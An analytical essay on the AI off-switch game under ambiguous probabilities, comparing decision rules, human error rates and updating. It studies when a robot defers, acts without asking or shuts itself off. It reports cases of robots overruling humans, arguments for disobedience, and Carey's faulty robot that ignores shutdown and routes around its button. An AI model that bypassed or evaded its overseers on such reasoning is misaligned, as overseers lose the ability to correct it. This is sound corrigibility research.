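### Why perfect information is a special case

In 1988, Peter Wakker showed that an agent who violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory will sometimes strictly prefer not to receive free information. Under this axiom, mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never reverses the agent's preference between them. Schlee's *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory* (1990) found that agents who follow that theory, a popular alternative to expected utility, may refuse imperfect information but never perfect information.

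Schlee (1991), in *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory*, then proved a much more general result. An agent is willing to accept free perfect information in every decision problem if and only if its preferences respect dominance. Respecting dominance is sufficient because an agent that learns the state before choosing can pick the best act for that state, so in every state it does at least as well as it would with any act chosen in advance.

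For the other direction, suppose an agent must choose between two lotteries and prefers the first, even though the second pays at least as much in every state. If it learns the state before choosing, it will take the second lottery's payment each time and so end up with the lottery it likes less. It would therefore rather choose without learning the state.

Schlee also assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whichever lottery it came from. A robot that minded having its plans rejected would violate this assumption, because it would value a payoff of 0 less after a refusal than after switching itself off. Such a robot might not defer even to a human who never errs.

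The agents in Schlee's theorem know the odds of their lotteries, so the theorem doesn't directly cover credal sets. Iskandar proves a similar result for maxmin agents: the value of perfect information is never negative. An agent who knows the state can get at least as high a payoff as any fixed option gives in that state. Its expected payoff is therefore at least as high under every distribution, and so is its lowest expected payoff across the credal set. The proof is short because the best way to use perfect information is the same under every distribution, since a robot that knows whether the plan is good doesn't need probabilities to decide what to do.

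The robot learns from Alice's answer whether $U$ is negative but not how large it is, so the answer isn't quite perfect information. But with only one plan to consider, the sign of $U$ is all the robot needs to choose between acting and switching off. The maxmin incentive to defer in the original game therefore equals the value of perfect information that Iskandar's formula gives for those two options.

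In a footnote, Neth suggests that for an information-averse robot, it may matter whether the human's decision takes effect automatically or the robot hears it and then chooses. If the human never errs, this makes no difference, just as it makes none for a robot with a single probability distribution, because her decision settles whether the plan is good under each distribution that gave that decision a nonzero probability.

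### How ambiguity changes the incentive

Dominance implies that the incentive to defer can't be negative, but not how large it is. Neither Neth nor Iskandar calculates the incentive for an off-switch game with a credal set, so the figures below come from applying the definitions to the running example.

Let $L$ be the lowest probability in the credal set that the plan is good. Acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p$. Both values rise with $p$, so both are lowest at $p = L$. A maxmin robot therefore values acting at $20L - 10$, deferring at $10L$ and switching off at 0, regardless of the highest probability in the set. When $L$ is at most 0.5, switching off is at least as good as acting, so the incentive to defer is $10L$. Above 0.5, acting is the better alternative to deferring, so the incentive is $10L - (20L - 10) = 10 - 10L$.

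Suppose the robot starts with the single probability 0.65, and new doubts gradually lower the bottom of its interval.

| $L$ | Act | Defer | Switch off | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | −6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the extra ambiguity strengthens the incentive to defer. Each drop of 0.01 in $L$ reduces the value of acting by 0.2 but the value of deferring by only 0.1, because Alice would stop the plan if it were bad. Once $L$ is below 0.5, the robot's best alternative to deferring is switching off, whose value doesn't depend on $L$, so the incentive shrinks as $L$ falls. At $L = 0$, the robot takes seriously the possibility that the plan is certainly bad. Deferring then guarantees it no more than switching off does, so it is indifferent between the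 two. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.5 or less, the incentive would have fallen from the start.

The robot with the two conflicting reports has $L = 0.4$, so its incentive is 4, slightly more than the 3.5 it would have if it averaged the reports to get 0.65. It would switch itself off if it had no human to ask. When a faultless human is available, it proposes the plan instead, and its expected payoff is at least 4. In this case, being able to defer makes a cautious robot more useful as well as easier to control.

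### Comparing it with robots that use a single probability

The maxmin robot's incentive of 4 is the same as that of a robot that believes $p = 0.4$. Robots with other single probabilities from the interval have incentives between 1 (at $p = 0.9$) and 5 (at $p = 0.5$). With only one plan, the maxmin incentive always lies between the smallest and largest incentives of robots that each use a single probability from the set, at least if the set is closed.

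To prove this, let $V(P)$ be the expected value of deferring under distribution $P$, and let $C(P) = \max\{\mathbb{E}_P[U], 0\}$ be the value of the better alternative. A robot that believes $P$ has an incentive of $V(P) - C(P)$. For the maxmin robot, deferring is worth the minimum of $V$. Its better alternative is worth the minimum of $C$, because switching off is worth 0 under every distribution. The maxmin incentive is therefore

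$$\Delta_{\text{maxmin}} = \min_P V(P) - \min_P C(P).$$

Let $Q$ be a distribution where $C$ is lowest. Since $V(Q)$ is at least the minimum of $V$, the maxmin incentive is at most $V(Q) - C(Q)$, which is the incentive of a robot that believes $Q$. Now let $R$ be a distribution where $V$ is lowest. Since $C(R)$ is at least the minimum of $C$, the maxmin incentive is at least $V(R) - C(R)$, the incentive of a robot that believes $R$.

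The maxmin robot's incentive to defer need not equal that of any single-probability robot in its set. Suppose that under one report, the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Under another, it has a 90% chance of being worth 4 and a 10% chance of being worth −2. Under the first report, deferring is worth 6 and acting is worth 2, so the incentive is 4. Under the second, deferring is worth 3.6 and acting is worth 3.4, so the incentive is 0.2. The maxmin robot takes the lower value for each option, 3.6 for deferring and 2 for acting, so its incentive is 1.6.

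The upper limit can fail when there are two rival plans. Iskandar gives an example with two strategies and two states, where the agent knows nothing about the probabilities. Each strategy pays 1 in a different state and −1 in the other. Perfect information guarantees the agent 1, but neither strategy guarantees more than −1 without it. The maxmin value of perfect information is therefore 2, although no single-probability agent would value it at more than 1.

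A maxmin robot also has a larger incentive to ask than any single-probability robot when the choice is between the sea and the mountains. Suppose the robot can offer Alice both trips and book whichever she picks, which is sure to be worth 6. Without her help, a maxmin robot would switch off and get 0, so it gains 6 by asking. A single-probability robot gains most from asking when it considers the two trips equally likely to be right. It would then expect 1 from booking either trip without Alice, so it gains only 5 by asking. If the maxmin robot could toss a coin between the trips, it could also count on 1 without her, and its gain from asking would fall to 5. Iskandar likewise finds that random choice removes the extra incentive.

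### Rules that permit more than one option

E-admissibility doesn't assign the incentive a number. Iskandar notes that rules of this kind need a further convention to give information a single value. An analyst can still check which moves E-admissibility permits.

E-admissibility always permits deferring to a human who never errs, because deferring maximises expected utility under every distribution in the set. It also permits acting if at least one distribution gives a bad plan probability zero, since acting is as good as deferring under that distribution. It likewise permits switching off if at least one distribution gives a good plan probability zero. Maximality gives the same answers in this game. The table compares the rules for three intervals.

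| Rule | $p$ from 0.4 to 0.9 | $p$ from 0.4 to 1 | $p$ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Defer | Defer | Defer or off |
| E-admissibility | Defer | Defer or act | Any of the three |
| Maximality | Defer | Defer or act | Any of the three |
| Alpha-maxmin | Defer | Defer if $\alpha$ > 0 | Defer if 0 < $\alpha$ < 1 |
| Minimax regret | Defer | Defer | Defer |

The middle column should worry a designer who plans to use E-admissibility, because a single overconfident source can make it permissible to act without asking. Suppose a model based on the records of Alice's past bookings gave probability 1 that she would welcome the plan, while the survey still gave 0.4. E-admissibility would then allow the robot to book the hotel without asking her, even though asking would be better under every other probability in its set. E-admissibility rules out acting only if every distribution the robot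 keeps gives a positive probability that the plan is bad.

Levi's further test, which favors the more secure option, would solve the problem in the middle column, where deferring has a lower expectation of 4 and acting has one of −2. It wouldn't settle the last column, where deferring and switching off both have a lower expectation of 0. A simpler rule works for every interval. The designer can have the robot discard any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some state. This leaves only deferring, and the robot loses nothing by following the rule.

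### When asking costs something

So far, asking Alice has not reduced the payoff. Now suppose she has to interrupt her work to answer, which reduces it by 1. Deferring then yields 9 if the plan is good and −1 if it is bad. Deferring no longer dominates the alternatives, because acting yields 10 when the plan is good and switching off yields 0 when it is bad.

For a maxmin robot, deferring is now worth $10L - 1$. This is better than switching off if $L$ is above 0.1 and better than acting if $L$ is below 0.9, so the robot defers between these two values and is indifferent at them. If deferring reduces the payoff by $c$ instead of 1, the range runs from $c/10$ to $1 - c/10$. It shrinks to a single point at $c = 5$, and for larger $c$ the robot never defers.

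Outside this range, the robot can fail to defer in two ways, which have different causes. If $L$ is above 0.9, it acts without asking. Ambiguity doesn't cause this, because every distribution in the robot's set then gives the plan more than a 90% chance of being good, and a robot that believed any one of them would also act.

If $L$ is below 0.1, the robot switches itself off without showing Alice the plan, and ambiguity may be the only reason. If the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.8, a robot that used the midpoint, 0.425, would expect a net payoff of 3.25 from asking, but the maxmin robot values asking at −0.5 and shuts down. In this example, more ambiguity can make a maxmin robot shut down too early, but it can't make the robot act without asking Alice.

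Under the other rules, a cost of asking deters the robot less easily. With the same interval and cost, a minimax-regret robot asks, because asking falls at most 0.5 short of the best option, while switching off could fall 7 short. An alpha-maxmin robot asks unless $\alpha$ is above about 0.93. E-admissibility and maximality permit both asking and switching off, but not acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that one could extend their model by penalizing the robot for disabling its off switch. A penalty of 1 would offset the cost of asking at the top of the range. Acting would be worth $20L - 11$, which is less than the value of asking, $10L - 1$, for every $L$ below 1. The penalty wouldn't help at the bottom, where the robot shuts down without disabling anything. To keep such a robot asking, a designer has to collect evidence that rules out the lowest probabilities or lower the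 cost of asking Alice. With $L = 0.05$, that cost would have to be less than 0.5 per answer.

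## Allowing for a human who can err

Alice may misread a booking page, answer in a hurry or be wrong about what she would enjoy. Once she can reject a good plan or approve a bad one, deferring to her no longer has the best payoff in every state. Even a robot that assigns a single probability to each event may then have reason to bypass her. Ambiguity can strengthen or weaken that reason, depending on whether the robot is unsure about the plan or about Alice.

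### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a small child to preschool with no adult on board. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the child can't tell whether it is doing it. To study less extreme cases, they modeled a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She approves a plan worth $U$ with probability

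$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unreliable she is. Near $\beta = 0$ she never errs, and as $\beta$ grows her decisions approach a coin toss. With $\beta = 5$, she wrongly rejects a plan worth 10 about 12% of the time and a plan worth 1 about 45% of the time.

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to defer is

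$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone, by stopping a plan with a positive mean or approving one with a negative mean. The term $|\mu| \Pr(C)$ is the expected loss from overruling the robot if her decisions were independent of the plan's worth. The other term is the gain from her decisions tracking the plan's worth, and it contains $\pi'$, the rate at which her chance of approving rises with $U$. If the incentive is negative, the robot acts when the mean is positive and switches itself off when the mean is negative. If the mean is 0, the loss term is 0, so the robot defers however noisy she is, as long as she is more likely to approve better plans.

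Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, consider a human whose judgments contain normally distributed noise, which makes both terms easy to calculate. Suppose the robot's belief about the plan's worth has a mean of 3, and Alice misjudges that worth by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. If the robot's belief has a standard deviation of 10, it gains about 2.3 by deferring. If the standard deviation is 3, it loses about 0.4 by deferring, so it acts instead. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

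### Five numbers that determine the robot's move

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, did without the bell curve and the particular formula for mistakes. They reduced the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability $p$ that the plan is good, the average benefit $g$ of a good plan, the average harm $h$ of a bad one, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the human judges a good plan and a bad plan correctly. Switching off is worth 0, and the other two moves are worth

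$$\text{act} = pg - (1-p)h, \qquad \text{defer} = p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)h.$$

Acting is therefore better than deferring exactly when

$$p(1-r_+)g > (1-p)\,r_-\,h.$$

The left side is the benefit lost when she rejects good plans, and the right side is the harm avoided when she rejects bad ones. Her wrong approvals don't appear, because a robot that acted without deferring would have carried out those plans anyway. They matter only when the robot compares deferring with switching off.

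In the proof, Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who errs as a rational person who sometimes has the opposite preferences. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is counterintuitive to model human error as a person trying to minimize her own utility. But the objection doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one.

A bigger limitation for an analyst is that the five numbers are enough only if Alice's mistakes on good plans are unrelated to how good the plans are, and likewise for bad plans. Suppose good plans are equally likely to be worth 2 or 18, and Alice wrongly rejects half of the small ones and none of the large ones. She rejects 25% of good plans, and the average good plan is worth 10, so the formula implies a loss of 2.5 per good plan, but the actual loss is 0.5. If people err mostly when little is at stake, the formula makes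 deferring look worse than it is.

When Alice has the same error rate $e$ on good and bad plans, the comparison depends on a single ratio, the expected benefit of the plan divided by its expected harm:

$$R = \frac{pg}{(1-p)h}.$$

Deferring is better than acting if $e/(1-e)$ is less than $1/R$, and better than switching off if $e/(1-e)$ is less than $R$. The robot tolerates fewer mistakes when its view of the plan is more one-sided, in either direction, and it never defers to someone who is wrong more than half the time.

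Neth uses the hotel example to show how few mistakes by Alice are enough to make Rob stop deferring to her. Her answer might mislead him because of a noisy channel, or because she is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. When the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth $40.5 - 41e$, where $e$ is the error rate. Rob therefore books without asking once the error rate passes about 1.2%. The same calculation for two other ranges shows how quickly this threshold falls as Rob becomes more confident.

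| Value of the booking | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Rob defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Rob in this example meets the conditions of Good's theorem, so he never expects to lose by learning Alice's answer. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because he would book whatever she said. Her refusal would lower the expected value of the booking to about 2.8, which is still above zero. Neth points out that a robot that listens to Alice and then ignores her is no safer than one that doesn't ask.

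The human's error rate also depends on what the robot asks. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a human who wrongly tells the robot to shut down 10% of the time. They argue that people will judge long plans with many contingencies much less accurately than single actions. Asking only about short, simple steps would keep the error rate down but take more of the human's time.

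### A rational human who knows less than the robot

A human can reason perfectly and still make decisions that the robot has grounds to distrust. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a human who wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has code that is equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

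| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. This policy is always right for modern code but always wrong for legacy code, because she refuses legacy code where it would work and approves it where it would fail. The robot can see which type of code it has, so it can raise the average payoff to 1.75 by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking.

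Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the robot has observed, and that never deferring is optimal if the robot knows everything relevant that the human has observed. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant of the game, code A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and code B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she approves the code only on version 2.0, and the robot asks about both types of code. If she sees the whole number, she also approves on version 1.1, which is right for code B but wrong for code A, so the robot runs code A without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the human no longer decides in half the cases.

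Garber and colleagues also give examples where a less informed robot defers less, so keeping a robot ignorant doesn't reliably make it defer more. Letting it report everything it has observed is better, because always deferring is then optimal again. But a channel that can carry only part of the information may reduce deference. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They do show that a robot may be unsure of Alice's error rate even if it has no doubts about her reasoning, because it may not know what she knows.

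### Ranges for the plan and for the human

The running example, with a plan worth +10 or −10, makes it possible to separate doubt about the plan from doubt about Alice. If she has the same error rate $e$ on good and bad plans, deferring is worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e).$$

Acting is still worth $10(2p-1)$ and switching off is worth 0. A robot with single values for $p$ and $e$ therefore defers when $e$ is at most $p$ and at most $1-p$. At $p = 0.65$, it accepts an error rate of up to 35%. If the robot is unsure of $e$ but can assign probabilities to its possible values, and these probabilities don't depend on whether the plan is good, its decision depends only on the average value of $e$.

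For a maxmin robot, $L$ is still the lowest value of $p$ in its set. Let $M$ be the highest error rate, and suppose that any value of $p$ can occur with any error rate. Deferring has its lowest value when the plan is as doubtful and Alice as unreliable as possible, so its lower expectation is $10(L-M)$. The lower expectation of acting is $10(2L-1)$. The maxmin incentive to defer is therefore

$$10(L - M) - \max\{10(2L-1),\, 0\} = 10\big(\min\{L,\, 1-L\} - M\big),$$

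and the robot defers when $M$ is at most $\min\{L, 1-L\}$. The highest value of $p$ and the lowest error rate play no part. With the two conflicting reports of 0.4 and 0.9 for $p$, the robot accepts an error rate of up to 40%, more than the 35% it would accept if it averaged the reports.

In the formula, the two kinds of ambiguity affect the incentive differently. A wider range of error rates can only reduce it, because the values of acting and switching off don't depend on Alice. As with a faultless human, lowering $L$ strengthens the incentive until $L$ reaches 0.5 and weakens it after that.

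Suppose first that the robot is unsure only about Alice. It knows that $p$ is 0.8, and its best guess for her error rate is 0.1, but the rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35. If the robot uses its best guess, it values deferring at 7 and acting at 6, so it defers. The maxmin robot assumes the highest error rate and values deferring at 4.5, so its caution about Alice's judgment leads it to book without asking her.

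Now suppose the robot knows that the human's error rate is 0.25 but is unsure about the plan. Its best guess for $p$ is again 0.8, and the range is 0.55 to 0.9. A robot that uses only the best guess acts, because acting is worth 6 and deferring 5.5. A maxmin robot evaluates both options at the worst case, $p = 0.55$, where acting is worth 1 and deferring 3, so it defers.

When both $p$ and Alice's error rate are uncertain, the maxmin robot may neither act nor defer. If $p$ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and the error rate anything from 0.05 to 0.35, deferring has a lower expectation of −0.5 and acting one of −4, so the robot switches itself off. A robot that used the midpoints, 0.6 and 0.2, would expect 4 from deferring and would defer. The maxmin robot switches off because $p$ could be low while Alice's error rate is high. If the evidence ruled out that combination, or showed that her error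 rate was below 0.3, it would defer.

| What is uncertain | Defer (lowest) | Act (lowest) | Off | Maxmin | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: $p$ = 0.8, $e$ from 0.05 to 0.35 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 | Act | Defer or act |
| The plan: $p$ from 0.55 to 0.9, $e$ = 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Defer | Defer or act |
| Both: $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9, $e$ from 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.5 | −4 | 0 | Off | Any of the three |

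E-admissibility permits deferring in all three cases but never requires it. When only Alice's error rate is uncertain, deferring is best for rates up to 0.2 and acting is best above that. When only the plan is in doubt, deferring is best for $p$ up to 0.75. When both are uncertain, each move is best for some pairs of values, but switching off is best only in a small part of the range, where $p$ is below 0.35 and Alice's error rate is higher than $p$. Maximality permits the same moves. If the robot uses Levi's security test to choose among the permitted options, it makes the same choices as the maxmin robot.

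Robots using the remaining rules defer to Alice more often. A minimax-regret robot defers in the second and third cases and is indifferent in the first, where deferring and acting both have a maximum regret of 1.5. An alpha-maxmin robot defers in the first case, where it doubts Alice, if $\alpha$ is below 0.5, so pessimism makes it less willing to defer. In the second case, where it doubts the plan, it defers if $\alpha$ is above about 0.43, so pessimism makes it more willing. In the third case it defers unless $\alpha$ is above about 0.94.

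With one plan, the maxmin incentive still lies between the smallest and largest incentives of robots that each use a single distribution from the set, since the earlier proof didn't assume that the human was faultless. When the robot is uncertain only about Alice, those incentives range from −1.5 to 1.5, and the maxmin incentive is −1.5. When it is uncertain only about the plan, they range from −1.5 to 2, and the maxmin incentive is 2. So a maxmin robot refuses to defer only if a robot using at least one of the distributions alone would also refuse.

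Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for robot policies that are robust to a class of human behavior, and a commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post favors robots that remain uncertain between several models of the human. Maxmin is one way to do that. But if one of the models describes a very unreliable human, a maxmin robot that is confident in its plan will act without asking.

### Whether refusing to defer is a fault

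Few people would want a robot to obey everyone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid, where many people could suffer or die if the system let a single person decide to shut it down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances, and discusses only cases where the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also argues that methods designed for such cases make systems perform much worse.

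In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalize the argument for disobedience. In their model, a human gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to infer what she wants. They prove that a robot that chooses the best action given everything it has inferred never does worse on average than one that follows every order. The two behave identically only if she is fully rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

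These proofs assume that the robot has an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about. Those robots disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient, and in the long run still did better than a robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, for example by following every order during a trial period and continuing if the orders don't fit the model.

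When only Alice's error rate is in doubt, the expected payoffs don't settle whether the maxmin robot is wrong to bypass her. Deferring yields 1.5 less than acting if her true error rate is 0.35, and 1.5 more if it is 0.05. But acting carries out a bad plan 20% of the time, while deferring does so at most 7% of the time. The robot acts anyway because maxmin guards against low expected payoffs rather than harm, and losing a good plan lowers the payoff as much as carrying out a bad one. If a bad plan were worth −30 instead of −10, the lowest expected payoff would be 3.1 for deferring and 2 for acting, so the same robot would defer.

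Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs a robot maximises may also leave out some of what people care about, in which case avoiding shutdown can be undesirable even when it gives the highest payoff in the model.

Neth accepts that a robot can rationally overrule an unreliable human. If Rob has good reason to think that Alice would love the hotel, her refusal may well be a mistake. But this justifies overruling her only if Rob's prior, the probabilities he starts with, is reasonable. Designers turned to the off-switch game because they didn't trust themselves to write down the right goal. If deference depends on the prior, they have to specify the prior correctly instead, which Neth expects to be just as hard.

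Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot is quite confident that people would accept this and not quite sure that it would understand their answer, so it goes ahead without asking. High stakes alone don't make the robot ask, because multiplying both the benefit and the harm by 1,000 leaves the ratio $R$ unchanged. The robot asks only if it rates the harm of a bad outcome highly enough relative to the benefit of a good one, and it may have got that comparison wrong.

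A maxmin robot's deference depends on only part of its prior. In the running example that part is $L$ and $M$, so a designer has two numbers to get right. Mistakes in these numbers have different effects. If the robot starts with $p$ between 0.8 and 0.9, adding a distribution with $p = 0.5$ to its set raises the human error rate it will accept from 20% to 50%. Adding one with $p = 0.1$ instead lowers it to 10%, and the robot shuts itself down if the human errs more often than that. If the robot is confident in the plan, adding a single far-fetched model of an unreliable Alice makes it bypass her.

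### The trouble with proving that a robot will defer

Neth draws a general dilemma from these results. If we assume that a robot maximises expected utility and has perfect access to what people want, we can prove that the robot will always defer, but real systems may not meet such strong assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but don't support the proof. Neth allows that some assumptions might be both realistic and strong enough to be useful, but sees no guarantee of finding them when so little is known about what advanced AI systems will be like.

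A designer could try to avoid the problem by building a robot that assumes people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate picture of human psychology. It is also not enough for robots to defer in most cases, since a single failure could do irreversible damage.

Credal sets partly solve this problem, because they allow a guarantee that holds for many priors at once. If Alice's highest error rate is below both $p$ and $1-p$ for every $p$ in the set, deferring has the highest expected utility under every distribution, and the robot defers under all five decision rules. With $p$ between 0.4 and 0.9, this requires an error rate below 10%. The designer doesn't need to know which prior is right or which rule the robot follows, but does need good evidence that Alice errs less than 10% of the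 time and that no credible evidence would put $p$ above 0.9.

Some of that evidence can come from tests. Suppose Alice judges a series of plans whose worth is already known, and the robot rules out any error rate that would give her less than a 5% chance of doing as well as she did. If $p$ is 0.8, the maxmin robot defers once $M$ is at most 20%, and 14 correct judgments in a row are enough to bring $M$ that low. In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, she would need 245 in a row. Both figures assume that the test plans are no easier to judge than the real ones, which is doubtful when the real plans have unfamiliar consequences.

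Carey (2017) had already argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that safety shouldn't depend on the robot's beliefs being right. In one example, a robot has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses the sign of part of its goal. The faulty robot is certain that its version of the goal is correct, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. When the robot is faulty, this leads to a loss of 50 half the time, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases. The robot can never gain more than 2, so no way of instructing it gives a positive expected payoff.

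If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, the human can secure an expected payoff of 0.9. Only one small module has to work, and that is much easier to verify than a whole prior. But hard-coding doesn't remove the robot's incentive to avoid the module. When Carey gave the faulty robot a route around the point where the human could press the button, the robot took it.

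## Updating on the human's answer when it widens the uncertainty

A robot that defers to Alice carries out her decision, so it never has to infer anything from her answer. A robot that only consults her has to decide how far her answer should change its beliefs. If it assigns a single probability to each event, Bayes' theorem determines the change. If it has a credal set, its range of probabilities can be wider after her answer than before, whether she approves the plan or rejects it.

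### Conditioning every distribution in the set

In the standard method, described in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007), the agent drops any distribution that gave the observed answer zero probability, conditions each of the others separately on the answer, and keeps the results as its new set. Economists call this *full Bayesian* updating.

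Suppose again that the plan is good with probability $p$ and that Alice has the same error rate $e$ on good and bad plans. Each pair of values then gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)e}, \qquad P(\text{good} \mid \text{rejection}) = \frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}.$$

Suppose the robot knows that $p$ is 0.6, so all its ambiguity is about Alice. The table gives the results for several error rates.

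| Error rate | Chance that she approves | Plan good, given approval | Plan good, given rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

If her error rate lies between 0.05 and 0.35, her approval changes the robot's probability from 0.6 to a range of 0.74 to 0.97, and her rejection changes it to a range of 0.07 to 0.45. The robot ends with an interval instead of a single number, but the whole interval is above 0.6 when she approves and below 0.6 when she rejects.

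Conditioning works badly for a robot that starts with no knowledge. If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and Alice might err, her answer leaves that range unchanged, because conditioning can't move a prior of 0 or 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Walley was not troubled by this, because an agent that begins in complete ignorance shouldn't expect much from its model, and nearly complete ignorance doesn't cause the problem. If $p$ starts between 0.01 and 0.99, for example, three approvals from independent reviewers who each err 10% of the time raise the lower bound to 0.88.

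The same problem can keep the robot from learning how reliable Alice is. Suppose each distribution in its set assigns Alice a fixed error rate, and she judges 14 test plans correctly. This record is about 140,000 times more probable if her error rate is 0.3 than if it is 0.7, but conditioning keeps both values because neither makes the record impossible. The test in the previous section therefore went beyond conditioning when it ruled out error rates that made her record too unlikely. A designer who wants the robot to learn by conditioning alone can give each distribution a spread of possible error rates, which will narrow as results come in.

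### When every answer widens the range

Now let Alice's error rate be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Approval turns 0.6 into the range 0.39 to 0.78, and so does rejection. This is *dilation*, the case in which every possible answer would widen the range of probabilities for the matter in doubt. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, define it strictly: the new range has to extend beyond the old one at both ends. For every answer $x$,

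$$\underline{P}(\text{good} \mid x) < \underline{P}(\text{good}) \leq \overline{P}(\text{good}) < \overline{P}(\text{good} \mid x),$$

where the lines mark the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. Under this definition, an error rate between 0.05 and 0.35 causes no dilation, because the ranges it produces, 0.74 to 0.97 and 0.07 to 0.45, both leave out the original 0.6.

Walley's two-coin example is simpler still. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, from always matching it to always differing from it. Before the first toss, the probability that the second will land heads is 1/2. Let $c$ be the unknown probability that the tosses match. If the first lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is $c$; if it lands tails, the probability is $1-c$. Since $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, seeing the first toss widens the probability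 of heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss landed.

The extra uncertainty in the example comes from the observer's ignorance of how the tosses were connected. This ignorance was there from the start, but it did not affect the probability of a second heads until the observer learned the result of the first toss. Alice's error rate has the same role in the off-switch game. If $p$ were 0.5, the probability that the plan is good given her approval would equal the probability that she was right, so any ambiguity about her judgment would become ambiguity about the plan.

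Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. They showed that dilation requires doubt about whether each answer counts for or against the hypothesis. Suppose the human's approval causes dilation. The lowest probability that the plan is good is then below every probability in the original set, including the one that the same distribution gave before the answer. Under that distribution, approval is therefore evidence against the plan. By the same reasoning, approval is evidence for the plan under the distribution that gives the highest probability afterward. If the set is convex, the human's answer is irrelevant under some average of the two distributions.

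This kind of doubt doesn't always produce dilation. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, give an example with two linked reports. In off-switch terms, one report gives $p = 0.3$ and an error rate of 0.3, and the other gives 0.7 for both. If Alice approves the plan, the probability that it is good is 0.5 under both reports, so the ambiguity disappears. If she rejects it, the range widens from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.16–0.84. Pedersen and Wheeler found a necessary and sufficient condition for dilation. In the game, each answer must lower the probability that the plan is good under every distribution that yields a probability close to the new minimum, and raise it under every distribution that yields one close to the new maximum.

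### What it takes for Alice's answer to dilate

In the off-switch game, this condition reduces to a check on Alice's error rate. At an error rate of exactly one half, her answer leaves $p$ unchanged. Below one half, approval raises $p$ and rejection lowers it. Above one half, the effects are reversed. When $p$ is known, dilation therefore occurs exactly when the robot considers possible some error rates below one half and some above it. A robot that thinks she is probably competent then avoids dilation only if it can rule out that her approval counts against the plan.

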